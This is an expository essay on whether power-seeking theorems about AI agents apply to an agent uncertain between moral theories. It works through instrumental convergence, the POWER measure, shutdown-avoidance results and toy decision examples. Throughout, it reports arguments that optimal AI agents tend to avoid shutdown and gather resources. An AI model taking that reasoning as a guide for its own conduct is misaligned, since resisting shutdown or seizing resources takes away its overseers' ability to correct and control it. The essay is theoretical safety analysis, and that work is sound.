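# Do power-seeking theorems apply to an agent uncertain between moral theories?

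## Power-seeking theorems and uncertainty about morality

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results showing that, in certain environments, most possible goals make it best for an agent to avoid shutdown and keep its options open. Researchers proved them to clarify a dispute in AI safety over how very capable systems would behave if nobody knew their goals. Moral uncertainty, a topic in ethics, concerns agents who must act without knowing which moral theory is right, even if they know all the relevant facts. They give some credence (degree of belief) to each of several theories.

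Power-seeking theorems and moral uncertainty both involve probabilities over things an agent might value, but they differ in who is unsure. In the theorems, the agent has exactly one goal, and an onlooker does not know what it is. Under moral uncertainty, the agent itself is unsure which moral theory is right, and it must make a single choice in light of every theory it takes seriously. It is not obvious that the theorems apply to such an agent.

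### The instrumental convergence thesis

The idea behind the theorems predates the mathematics. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its usual form and name, the instrumental convergence thesis. According to this thesis, some things are useful for achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

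An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Resources help with small goals as well as large ones. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check the count, and then to verify that check, as long as this doesn't sacrifice anything else it cares about. Bostrom also notes that an agent that heavily discounts the future may not bother to develop a technology, and that an agent may have a final value that requires it to abstain from one. Moral theories that forbid certain means would supply values of this kind.

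Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) observed in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* that some readers found the thesis obvious and others found it preposterous, and that the arguments for it had so far been "purely philosophical". Their own model divides the universe into regions. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final state of each region, and its actions in a region can use up resources or produce them. An extra resource only adds to what the agent can do. So an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by exploiting it, provided this produces at least as many resources as it uses, and it gains whenever its best plan elsewhere needs the resources the region yields.

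That model assumes the existence of resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and proves from symmetries of the environment alone that most reward functions favour keeping options open. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the approach to decision-makers that do not choose optimally, and Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended it to agents produced by training. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) studies the question in finite decision trees, where the agent may have any utility function over final outcomes and need not add up rewards over time.

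Critics doubt that the theorems show as much as people want them to. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks theorists turned to proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into the claim that power raises the chance of achieving a goal and the claim that agents will pursue power. The second doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, even with no risk of being caught, because the welfare of others and the rule of law matter too. An agent who acts on several values together in this way is close to the situation of someone who divides their credence among moral theories.

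Gallow tested the thesis on agents with randomly selected desires. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but does not count power-seeking among them. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis depends on what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the standard philosophical accounts of promotion supports the alarming version of the thesis.

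### States, policies, rewards and discounting

Turner and colleagues state their results for Markov decision processes. A career choice can illustrate the terms. A school-leaver can take a job in a local shop and stay there, or she can train for a year, then become either a nurse or a teacher and stay in that profession.

Each situation she can be in is a state: having just left school, working in the shop, training, nursing, or teaching. In each state she has one or more actions, and each action leads to a next state with a fixed probability (here always 1). The next state depends only on the present state and the action. The states, actions and probabilities make up the Markov decision process. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state. She has three policies worth distinguishing: work in the shop, train and then nurse, or train and then teach.

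A reward function assigns each state a number, which measures how good it is to be there for one step, in this case a year. Suppose the shop gets 5, training 0, nursing 4 and teaching 7. The discount rate, written γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each year of delay. Counting from next year, the shop is worth

5 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 5 / (1 − γ),

while training followed by teaching is worth

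0 + 7γ + 7γ² + … = 7γ / (1 − γ).

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted sum. Training has the higher sum when 7γ is greater than 5, or γ is above about 0.71. Below that, she is too impatient to give up a year's reward.

So far this concerns only one reward function, but the theorems concern many at once. If an onlooker did not know which of the three jobs should get the 4, which the 5 and which the 7, there would be six possible assignments, and training would be optimal for a patient school-leaver in four of them.

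### Acting on several moral theories at once

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) opens with the example of Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows these facts but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know what she ought to do.

In this framework, a decision-maker has a set of options and a credence in each of several moral theories. Under each theory, an option has some degree of choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. The problem is to determine which option is appropriate given the credences. Philosophers have proposed several methods, which can give different answers even in Alice's case. Suppose she has credence 0.40 in a theory on which the meal is better by 1 unit, 0.35 in a theory on which donating is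 better by 3 units, and 0.25 in a theory on which donating is better by 10 units.

The simplest method, usually called My Favourite Theory, is to follow whichever theory one has most credence in. Under it, Alice goes to the restaurant. Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) defended the method, with extra rules for ties, but Gustafsson has since turned against it. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) describes sequences of choices in which the method leads to something worse in expected moral value according to every theory the agent has any credence in.

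A second method, My Favourite Option, picks the option most likely to be right. For Alice that is donating, since theories with a combined credence of 0.60 favour it. The method doesn't take stakes into account, so it would still recommend donating if those theories rated it only a hundredth of a unit better. According to Gustafsson's argument, it also has the problem with sequences of choices.

Stakes do count when one maximises expected choiceworthiness, which is the method MacAskill and colleagues defend as the default. The expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

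C₁W₁(A) + C₂W₂(A) + … ,

where Cᵢ is the agent's credence in theory i and Wᵢ(A) is the choiceworthiness of A on that theory. Measured against the alternative, the meal has 0.40 × 1 = 0.40 in its favour, and donating has 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 10 = 3.55. Alice should donate.

The sum makes sense only if a unit on one theory equals a unit on another, and often there seems to be no fact of the matter. Some theories only rank options. Others assign amounts, but on a scale whose zero and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give the example of one theory that measures in "utils" and another that measures in "micro-utils". The difference in units alone would give the second theory far more influence. One remedy, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores to the same spread before weighting them by credence. Ecoffet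 and Lehman also tried Nash voting, in which each theory gets an equal number of votes to distribute over a series of decisions. The agent scales the votes by credence and takes the action with the largest total.

Ecoffet and Lehman also put moral theories into the same formalism that Turner and colleagues use. Each theory's choiceworthiness function serves as a reward function, and the credences are fixed in advance. If the theories share a scale, maximising expected choiceworthiness is the same as maximising a single reward function, the credence-weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness functions. However, Ecoffet and Lehman let choiceworthiness depend on the action taken as well as the states before and after it, whereas in Turner and colleagues' theorems reward depends only on the state.

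*Accounting for Context* (2026) proposes guiding AI decisions by credences in ethical theories and adjusting those credences to the circumstances. For example, a small robot with little computing power should give less weight to consequentialist theories, because they do badly when there is no time or capacity to work out consequences.

### The informal argument

Together, the literatures on power-seeking and moral uncertainty suggest an argument that a morally uncertain agent should seek power. Whatever turns out to be morally important, an agent with more resources and more open options can do more about it. For example, a utilitarian can use money to relieve suffering, and an egalitarian can use it to reduce inequality. So nearly every theory in which the agent has credence gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid irreversible steps. If nearly every theory agrees, how the agent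 combines them hardly matters. On this argument, moral uncertainty strengthens the case for seeking power, because an unsure agent has more possible ends to provide for.

John Rawls used a similar idea in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own conception of a good life. They would still want what he called primary goods, such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, because these are useful whatever their conception turns out to be. Sharadin counts this as an earlier use of convergent instrumental reasons and notes that it is benign, since Rawls's choosers have reason to seek fair terms of cooperation, whereas Bostrom's agents have reason to seize resources. Bostrom applied a version of the argument to humanity as a whole in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that if we are deeply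 unsure what would be valuable, there is great option value in preserving our ability to recognise value later and act accordingly.

Both predecessors of the informal argument assume that those choosing will later know more. Rawls's choosers will find out what they care about once they return to their lives, and Bostrom's humanity is supposed to grow wiser. The informal argument leaves out this assumption, so its agent has only credences and may never learn which theory is right.

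The step from "nearly every theory agrees" to "the agent should do it" is also weaker than it looks. It borrows its force from a principle that is hard to deny: if one option is wrong on every theory one believes possible, and another is permissible on all of them, that counts heavily against the first. But theories can agree on a first step while disagreeing about what the step is for. Return to the school-leaver, and let the numbers now stand for moral value. She has credence 0.6 in a theory that prizes education, on which the shop gets 5, nursing 4 and teaching 7. She has credence 0.4 in a theory that prizes the relief of pain, on which the shop gets 5, nursing 9 and teaching 2. Training gets 0 on both, and γ is 0.8. The discounted sums, with numbers invented for the illustration, are these:

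| Policy | Education theory (0.6) | Relief-of-pain theory (0.4) | Weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Train, then nurse | 16 | 36 | 24 |
| Train, then teach | 28 | 8 | 20 |

On each theory taken alone, the best policy begins with training, which keeps her options open. But if she maximises expected choiceworthiness with her current credences, she takes the job in the shop. No single way of using the options that training keeps open is better than the shop job on both theories. So the informal argument is invalid as it stands, at least for an agent that combines theories in this way and does not expect its credences to change.

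No publication appears to have applied the power-seeking theorems directly to moral credences. The closest is Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019). Eckersley starts from proofs that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of our strong ethical intuitions, and concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should have explicitly uncertain objectives. Eckersley also conjectures, contrary to the power-seeking argument, that agents with such objectives will mostly not disempower others.

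This conjecture is unproven, and it may be about a different kind of agent. Eckersley's preferred systems can face two outcomes with no way to trade one off against the other, and they may respond by doing nothing, asking a human or looking for a clearly better action. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness never faces this situation, because it converts its uncertainty into a single ranking. It then acts on that ranking as single-mindedly as an agent with no moral uncertainty. Eckersley rejects weighting theories by probability on the ground that it implicitly assumes an exchange rate between them. So even if the conjecture is true, it leaves open what happens to agents that accept such a rate.

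### The question stated precisely

Suppose an agent in a Markov decision process has fixed credences over moral theories and one method of combining them. It must choose between an action that closes off most futures and one that keeps more of them open. Under what conditions is the second action appropriate for the same reason that it is optimal for most reward functions?

The theorems do not settle whether a particular agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness on a common scale will favour open options. Such an agent has a known reward function, namely the weighted sum, and Turner and colleagues point out that their results hold even when the reward function is known. The theorems compare that function with all the versions of it that result from swapping which states get which rewards. They establish that at least as many versions favour the open options as favour the closed ones,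 but not which options the agent's own version favours.

The count is still informative to an onlooker who doesn't know the agent's goal. Tarsney defines this ignorance as treating any assignment of utilities to outcomes as exactly as likely as the same utilities assigned in a different order. An agent's own moral credences need not have this symmetry, and the agent acts on their combination rather than on a random draw from them. Applying the theorems to a morally uncertain agent therefore requires assumptions that the original proofs did not need, or needed only in another form, and seven of these can be tested separately.

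- The environment has the right symmetry, so that the futures which stay open include a relabelled copy of the futures on the other side.
- The agent expects to learn something about morality before it has to use the options it has kept.
- Its method of combining theories preserves what most of them favour.
- Its credences do not favour some outcomes over others from the outset.
- It is patient enough to pass up a reward now for a better one later.
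- The theories it believes in judge only the states it reaches, and have no objection to the acts by which it gets there.
- The additional options are worth what they cost. Where they cost nothing, an argument for keeping them may not need the symmetry at all.

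## A fork with a shutdown state: what the original theorem proves

The first assumption on that list is symmetry in the environment. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that starts in a state with three exits. The agent can go left, go right or shut down, and it can never return to the start.

### The environment and the agent's options

The example has eight states. The labels below are simpler than the arrows in the original.

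| State | Where the agent can be next |
|---|---|
| Start | L₀, R₀ or Off |
| L₀ (entrance on the left) | L₁ or L₂ |
| L₁ | L₁ or L₂ |
| L₂ | L₁ only |
| R₀ (entrance on the right) | R₁ or R₂ |
| R₁ | R₁ or R₂ |
| R₂ | R₁ or R₂ |
| Off (shutdown) | Off only |

The left and right sides differ only in where the agent can settle. It can settle in L₁, R₁ or R₂, but it must leave L₂ one step after entering.

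Turner and colleagues use visit distributions to compare the three exits without mentioning rewards. A policy's visit distribution lists how often the agent will be in each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit. If chance plays a part, the list gives expected visits. An agent that shuts down at once makes one visit to Start and γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) discounted visits to Off. An agent that goes right and settles in R₂ makes one visit to Start, γ to R₀ and γ²/(1 − γ) to R₂. A policy's value under a reward function is the sum, over all states, of each state's visits multiplied by its reward.

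In this framework, an agent's options are the visit distributions it can bring about. Shutting down gives it one option. Going left gives it four, because from L₀ it can enter L₁ or L₂ first and then either settle in L₁ or keep alternating between the two. Going right gives it counterparts of all four, plus two more in which it settles in R₂. Some of these options are never the single best, whatever the rewards. For example, alternating between R₁ and R₂ is never better than staying in the better of the two. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated, and several of their results ignore them.

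The theorems need an environmental symmetry in which one set of options contains a copy of another. This holds if exchanging states in pairs, while leaving the remaining states alone, turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. In the example, L₀ is exchanged with R₀, L₁ with R₁ and L₂ with R₂, while Start and Off stay as they are. "Go left and settle in L₁" becomes "go right and settle in R₁", and the other three left-hand options also become options on the right. So the right contains a copy of the left, but the left doesn't contain a copy of the right, because the agent can settle in two states on the right and only one on the left.

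### POWER

Turner and colleagues adopt the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure of it, written POWER, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − r(s)],

where V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy starting from state s, r(s) is the reward of s itself, and E is the average over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract r(s) because an agent has no control over being where it already is. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

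Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. The paper gives these values:

- Off has POWER 1/2. The agent will get Off's reward for ever, and a single draw averages 1/2.
- R₁ has POWER 2/3. The agent can spend its whole future in whichever of R₁ and R₂ has the higher reward, and the higher of two draws averages 2/3.
- L₁ has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). On the first step the agent can take the better of L₁ and L₂, which averages 2/3. On the second step it will be in L₁ in either case, which averages 1/2, and the pattern then repeats.

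The value for L₁ falls from nearly 2/3 for a very impatient agent to about 0.58 for a very patient one, so it always lies between the other two. The entrances L₀ and R₀ lead to the same states as L₁ and R₁ respectively, so each has the same POWER as its counterpart. Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with at least as much POWER. With these random rewards, going right seeks more POWER than going left, and going left seeks more than shutting down.

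This ranking depends on the distribution. If all the probability is on the reward function that gives 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off has the maximum POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim that holds for any starting distribution.

### Counting the versions

The theorem defines "most" by counting. A reward function's orbit is the set of reward functions produced by reassigning its rewards among the states in every possible way. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution produced by relabelling the states. Right beats left for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour right as favour left, so ties are allowed.

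Small orbits can be counted by hand. In the table below, a version favours right over left if going right is optimal for it and going left is not. These counts follow from the definitions, though Turner and colleagues do not give them. The second row assumes γ = 0.9, and the other two hold for any γ strictly between 0 and 1.

| Rewards | Versions in the orbit | Right against left | Right against shutdown |
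|---|---|---|---|
| One state gets 1, the rest get 0 | 8 | 3 to 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Two states get 1, the rest get 0 | 28 | 10 to 8 | 13 to 7 |
| Six states get 1, the rest get 0 | 28 | 11 to 6 | 6 to 7 |

Right never loses to left. The proof that it can't, in any orbit, uses the same exchange of states that showed the right to contain a copy of the left:

1. Take a reward function for which going left is optimal and going right is not. Let v be the value of the best option on the left. Every option on the right is worth less than v, and shutting down is worth at most v.
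2. Exchange the rewards of L₀ and R₀, of L₁ and R₁, and of L₂ and R₂. The best left-hand option has a counterpart on the right that makes the same visits to the corresponding states. That counterpart is now worth v.
3. Each left-hand option is now worth what its counterpart on the right was worth before, which was less than v.
4. Off has kept its reward, so shutting down is still worth at most v. Going right is now optimal and going left is not.
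5. Doing the exchange a second time restores the original rewards, so two different reward functions can never turn into the same one. Every version that favours left therefore has its own partner, in the same orbit, that favours right.

Right can also win in more versions than left, because some versions that favour right have no partner that favours left. If L₂ and R₂ are the two states with reward 1, right wins because the agent can stay in R₂ but can be in L₂ only every other step. Swapping the sides leaves these rewards unchanged. If the rewards are at L₂ and R₁, right wins again, but the partner version, with rewards at L₁ and R₂, is a tie. These two cases account for the difference between 10 and 8 in the second row.

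The argument works for distributions too. If left is more likely than right to be optimal under some distribution, the exchange produces a distribution under which right is more likely. A similar argument applies to POWER.

### What the environment has to supply

Turner and colleagues prove four main results of this kind, and each needs something different from the environment.

Proposition 6.6 shows that if the options from one state contain a copy of the undominated options from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions, at every discount rate. In the example, this puts R₁ above L₁, and both above Off. But the comparisons hold only in pairs, because the versions on which Off has less POWER than L₁ need not be the ones on which L₁ has less than R₁.

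Proposition 6.9 compares two actions and also holds at every discount rate. The options after one action must contain a copy of the options after the other. For the conclusion about POWER, the agent must also be unable to return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options. For the conclusion about which action is optimal, the agent must have no way to reach the states on either side except by taking one of the two actions, or an equivalent one, at the fork. Without this condition, exchanging the sides could also change the value of some third course of action, and step 4 of the proof would fail. The example meets all these conditions when right is compared with left. Turner and colleagues suggest that the proposition explains why optimal policies would tend not to break a vase in a robot's path straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer options.

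Thorstad takes this proposition to rank right above left and left above shutdown at every discount rate. The part about shutdown doesn't follow. An agent that shuts down is in Off from the next step onwards, for ever. An agent that goes right has to pass through R₀, where it can't stay, so no option on the right is a copy of shutting down. The last row of the table shows that the gap is real. With six good states and two bad ones, shutdown beats right by 7 to 6, and a similar count has it beating left by 11 to 5. When nearly every state is good, the main thing is to avoid the bad ones, and an agent that shuts down passes through the fewest states. (Survival does better if left and right count together. In that orbit, 7 versions make it optimal only to survive, 2 make it optimal only to shut down, and the rest are ties.)

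The results about shutdown concern agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, which is the case γ = 1. A single step through R₀ makes no difference to such an agent, because only the long-run share of time it spends in each state matters. Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other, then for most distributions the larger set is at least as likely to include a pattern with the highest average reward, provided that no state in either set also appears in one of the remaining undominated patterns. In the orbit where shutdown beat right by 7 to 6, right wins by 7 to 1 when the agent maximises average reward.

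Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent can settle. If the agent could settle in at least one other state instead, most reward functions make it at least as likely that the best average reward lies somewhere other than the first state. With a third such state, the converse is false. Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance from this result, because an agent can't leave Off and so must never enter it if it is to end up elsewhere. In their example, the agent can settle in any of four states, L₁, R₁, R₂ or Off. If the rewards are independent uniform draws, each of the four is equally likely to have the highest reward. Shutting down therefore maximises average reward a little less than a quarter of the time, because alternating between L₁ and L₂ sometimes does better.

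The corollary only constrains where agents end up. It implies that a robot will tend not to stay for ever at one particular spot in a room, though it may still cross that spot. Shutdown is a special case because it is irreversible, so an agent that enters it also ends up there. In Pac-Man, moving into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. For most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states, then, an agent maximising average reward does not move into the ghost, even though few of those assignments resemble the game's own scoring.

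In the abstract of the version published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Turner and colleagues write that many environments where someone can shut down or destroy the agent have the right symmetry. In the body, they describe the symmetries needed for Propositions 6.6 and 6.9 as hard to satisfy, and they expect the average-reward results to apply more widely. A robot that can move between three similar rooms has three similar sets of long-run patterns, one for each room. Irregular randomness can spoil the match, because sets that are almost alike don't count as copies. All the results assume a finite, fully observable environment and an agent that chooses optimally. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

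The symmetry also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, and Thorstad builds an objection on this. Suppose we replace Off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state might stand for some internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of both the left and the right side, so most reward functions favour entering it. Designers could then easily remove the danger by offering their agents a Dreamland. One might reply that a sophisticated agent would see the states in Dreamland as much the same and value them alike. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply but thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive, since we could then learn little about what an agent will do by counting states.

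The reply is persuasive for moral theories, because under most of them it makes no difference whether a machine has counted forty sheep or forty-one.

### Whose uncertainty?

Turner and colleagues introduce the distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". They have in mind someone about to deploy a system without knowing exactly what it will optimise, or someone reasoning about future agents whose details are still unknown. POWER and optimality probability are therefore averages over possible agents, each of which knows its own reward function.

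Thorstad restates the theorems with the agent's own credences over reward functions as the distribution. The algebra stays the same, but the probability that going right is optimal changes meaning. It was an observer's estimate of what some agent will do, and it is now the agent's credence that going right is best according to the true theory. The agent must also choose its policy without knowing which theory is true, whereas each possible agent in an observer's distribution in effect chooses knowing its own reward function.

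The original theorem is about the observer's uncertainty, and even an observer can't treat the count as a forecast, because "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others in practice. Designers usually try to specify good reward functions, so they are not picking from the orbit at random.

Thorstad takes this point further with an agent that assigns 3 to Off, 2 to each of L₁ and L₂, 1 to each of R₁ and R₂, and 0 to the rest. This agent wants to shut down. If the values of Off and R₁ were swapped, it would go right instead, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. In Thorstad's view, the most natural way to make the count relevant to behaviour is to say that the agent was lucky, because slightly different training could easily have produced a version that avoids shutdown. The theorem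 doesn't establish that claim about training.

### What the count leaves open for a morally uncertain agent

On the second reading, the same gap is the first limit on applying the theorems to moral uncertainty. Suppose L₁ is a valley preserved as a wetland, and R₂ is the same valley covered with houses. The agent has credence 0.7 in a theory on which only the wetland has value and 0.3 in a theory on which only the houses do. So it has credence 0.7 that going left is optimal and 0.3 that going right is.

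This doesn't contradict Proposition 6.9. The orbit of the agent's credences has 56 members, one for each way of choosing a state for the theory with credence 0.7 and a different state for the theory with credence 0.3. Of these, 27 make right more likely to be optimal, 27 make left more likely, and 2 are ties, so the proposition only just holds. The agent's credences are among the 27 that favour left. Their mirror image gives credence 0.7 to a theory on which only R₁ has value. If R₁ is a quarry, quarries matter on that theory just as wetlands matter on the original one. The proof needs this theory to exist as a mathematical object, but the agent may have no credence in it.

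So the theorem doesn't settle what the agent's own credences favour, with one exception, which Turner and colleagues prove as Lemma B.3. Some distributions stay the same however one relabels the states, so each is the only member of its orbit. A claim that holds for most distributions must hold for at least half the members of every orbit, allowing for ties, so it must hold for the member of a one-member orbit. If an agent's credences are of this kind, going right is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as going left.

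Credences of this kind are exchangeable. Treating the reward of each state as an independent draw from the same distribution gives exchangeable credences, and this is the case Turner and colleagues single out. But independence isn't required. An onlooker who is ignorant in Tarsney's sense also has exchangeable credences.

Such ignorance can be reasonable for an onlooker, but it is a very demanding condition for an agent with moral views. If the agent has some credence in a theory, it must have the same credence in every relabelled version of that theory. A theory that gives the eight states eight different values has 40,320 versions, and even a theory that singles out one state, such as the wetland, has eight. So an agent with credence in fewer than eight theories can't have exchangeable credences in this environment unless each of those theories values all eight states equally.

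More theories alone would not be enough, because exchangeability also requires every state, including Off, to have the same expected value and the same chance of being the best. This means that what happens in a state cannot affect how good the agent expects it to be. But people usually give credence to a moral theory because of what it implies about particular things, such as suffering or broken promises, so real moral credences may well violate this requirement.

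A weaker condition is enough for a single fork. The proof uses only one exchange of states, so the agent's credences need to stay the same only under that exchange. If left were more likely to be optimal than right, exchanging the sides would make right more likely than left. Since the exchange doesn't change the credences, both would have to be true, which is impossible. In the example, the agent would have to treat L₀ and R₀, L₁ and R₁, and L₂ and R₂ as morally interchangeable, but it could hold any view about Off. This is still a substantial condition. An agent that distinguishes wetlands from quarries doesn't meet it, and the condition has to hold at each new fork for whatever exchange of states applies there.

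If an agent has exchangeable credences, Lemma B.3 ensures that going right is at least as likely as going left to be optimal by the true theory. But this comparison of probabilities doesn't yet give the agent a reason to go right. The advantage of going right is that the agent can settle in whichever of R₁ and R₂ is better. An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness gains from this only if it learns something about which is better while it can still choose.

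## Stop now or continue: why the agent must expect to learn

A small example shows how the choice to stop or continue depends on learning. An agent looks after a plot of woodland and has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories, which share a scale. On theory 1 only human health has value, and on theory 2 only wild nature does. A buyer offers, for today only, to build a small clinic and leave most of the trees standing. If the agent sells, it has no further choices to make. If it keeps the land, it must choose next year between building a hospital over the whole plot (y) and protecting the whole wood (z).

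| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop (sell now) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Continue, then y | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Continue, then z | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Continue, learn which theory is right, then choose | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Continuing, like the school-leaver's training, is best on each theory taken alone, so its optimality probability is 1 when the agent's credences are used as the distribution. But an agent that will know no more next year than today should sell, because continuing gives it only 0.5, even if it tosses a coin between y and z.

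This agent sells because its credence is split so evenly between the two theories. With credence p in theory 1 and no prospect of learning, continuing is worth the larger of p and 1 − p, which is above 0.6 only if the agent has credence above 0.6 in one of the theories. An unsure agent therefore has less reason here than a confident one to keep its options open, contrary to the informal argument for power-seeking.

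If the agent will find out which theory is right before next year's decision, continuing is worth 1. If it will instead get a signal that points to the right theory with probability q, whichever theory that is, it can follow the signal and score 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise. Continuing is then worth q, so it beats selling only when q exceeds 0.6. (A signal that is wrong more than 60% of the time would do just as well if the agent knew this and did the opposite.) If the agent will learn either the whole truth or nothing, continuing beats selling when the chance of learning the truth is above one in five. In every version the information has to arrive between the two decisions, because learning the truth after building the hospital doesn't make continuing worth more.

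An agent that does not expect to learn can still have a reason to continue if one of the later options is good enough on average. For example, it would keep the land if it could carry out its own compromise next year, worth 0.7 on both theories. Having both y and z available would not give it the same reason to continue.

### The best on average and the average of the best

An agent that never learns has to follow the same policy whichever theory is right, so it acts on a single reward function, the credence-weighted average. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites this as a well-known fact about Markov decision processes and points out that it depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward function.

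An agent that will learn the right theory before it acts can choose a different policy for each theory. Writing V(π) for the value of policy π, the prospects of the two agents are

non-learner: the maximum over π of E[V(π)],

learner: E[the maximum over π of V(π)].

The learner's figure is always at least as high as the non-learner's, and the difference is the value to the agent of finding out the truth in time. In the woodland, once the agent has decided to continue, the figure is 0.5 for the non-learner and 1 for the learner.

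POWER averages the best value achievable under each reward function, so it measures how good a state is for an agent that learns on arrival which reward function is right. Tarsney likewise defines the value of a decision tree, for a given utility function, as the expected utility of the best strategy for that function. This approach suits an onlooker's purposes, but it overstates what the options are worth to a single agent with fixed credences over many theories.

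The overstatement matters most when the agent's credences are exchangeable, the case in which the theorem also applied to the agent's own credences. The following consequence appears to be unpublished, though it follows in only three steps.

1. Under exchangeable credences, every state has the same expected reward. Call it m.
2. The agent is always in some state. Whatever its policy, its discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).
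3. Each visit is worth m on average, so every policy has the same expected value, m/(1 − γ).

A non-learner with exchangeable credences is therefore indifferent between all policies, including shutting down immediately. This holds in every environment and at every discount rate below 1. This indifference is consistent with Lemma B.3, which compares only how likely each action is to be optimal.

The table below again uses the fork with eight states, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. The last column is calculated from the formula for POWER, with the non-learner's value in place of the optimal value.

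| State | Learner (POWER) | Non-learner |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L₁ | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| R₁ | 0.67 | 0.50 |

So the entire advantage of R₁ over shutdown comes from learning.

Turner and colleagues come close to this result in an appendix on agents that can't work out the best policy. They note that some policy would have the reader choose a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER relative to a rule that assigns each reward function the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, the agent can reach five final states, but random exploration will almost certainly miss two of them. At first the agent knows nothing about its surroundings and acts at random whatever the reward function, so its POWER is the average reward of one state. Once it knows how to reach three of the final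 states, its POWER is the average of the best of three draws. If it knows how to reach all five, its POWER is the average of the best of five. With uniform rewards these figures are 1/2, 3/4 and 5/6.

Turner and colleagues' agent doesn't know its environment, and a morally uncertain agent doesn't know the right reward function, but neither can fit its policy to the reward function. Turner and colleagues give the first figure only for the starting state and for independent, identically distributed rewards. The three steps above extend it to every state and to all exchangeable credences, so an agent whose policy ignores the reward function has the same POWER everywhere. Turner and colleagues also remark that a limited agent gains power by improving its rule, and by that standard a morally uncertain agent gains power by learning which moral theory is right.

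An agent with exchangeable credences loses nothing by keeping its options open even if it never learns, so even a tiny chance of learning gives it a reason to do so. Suppose it has probability ε of learning the right theory when it arrives on either side of the fork, and otherwise never learns. On the scale of the table, shutting down is worth 0.5, going left about 0.5 + 0.09ε and going right about 0.5 + 0.17ε, so it should go right for any ε above zero. The woodland agent needs a much better chance of learning because its credences aren't exchangeable. Selling has a higher expected score than y or z, and the agent gives that up if it keeps its options open.

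The indifference can also disappear without learning if the agent's credences have only the weaker symmetry that is enough for a single fork, which means they stay the same when left and right are swapped. L₁ and R₁ then have the same expected reward, and so do L₂ and R₂, but L₂'s may be higher than L₁'s. If it is, even a non-learner prefers right to left, because it can stay in R₂ for good but can be in L₂ only every other step. It goes right because it already expects R₂ to be the better place to settle, not to keep a choice open. If L₂ has no such advantage over L₁, the non-learner is indifferent between left and right.

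### Free information and flexibility

The gap between learners and non-learners is an instance of a standard result in decision theory. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by collecting free information before it decides. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and adds that Frank Ramsey had also anticipated it in an unpublished note.

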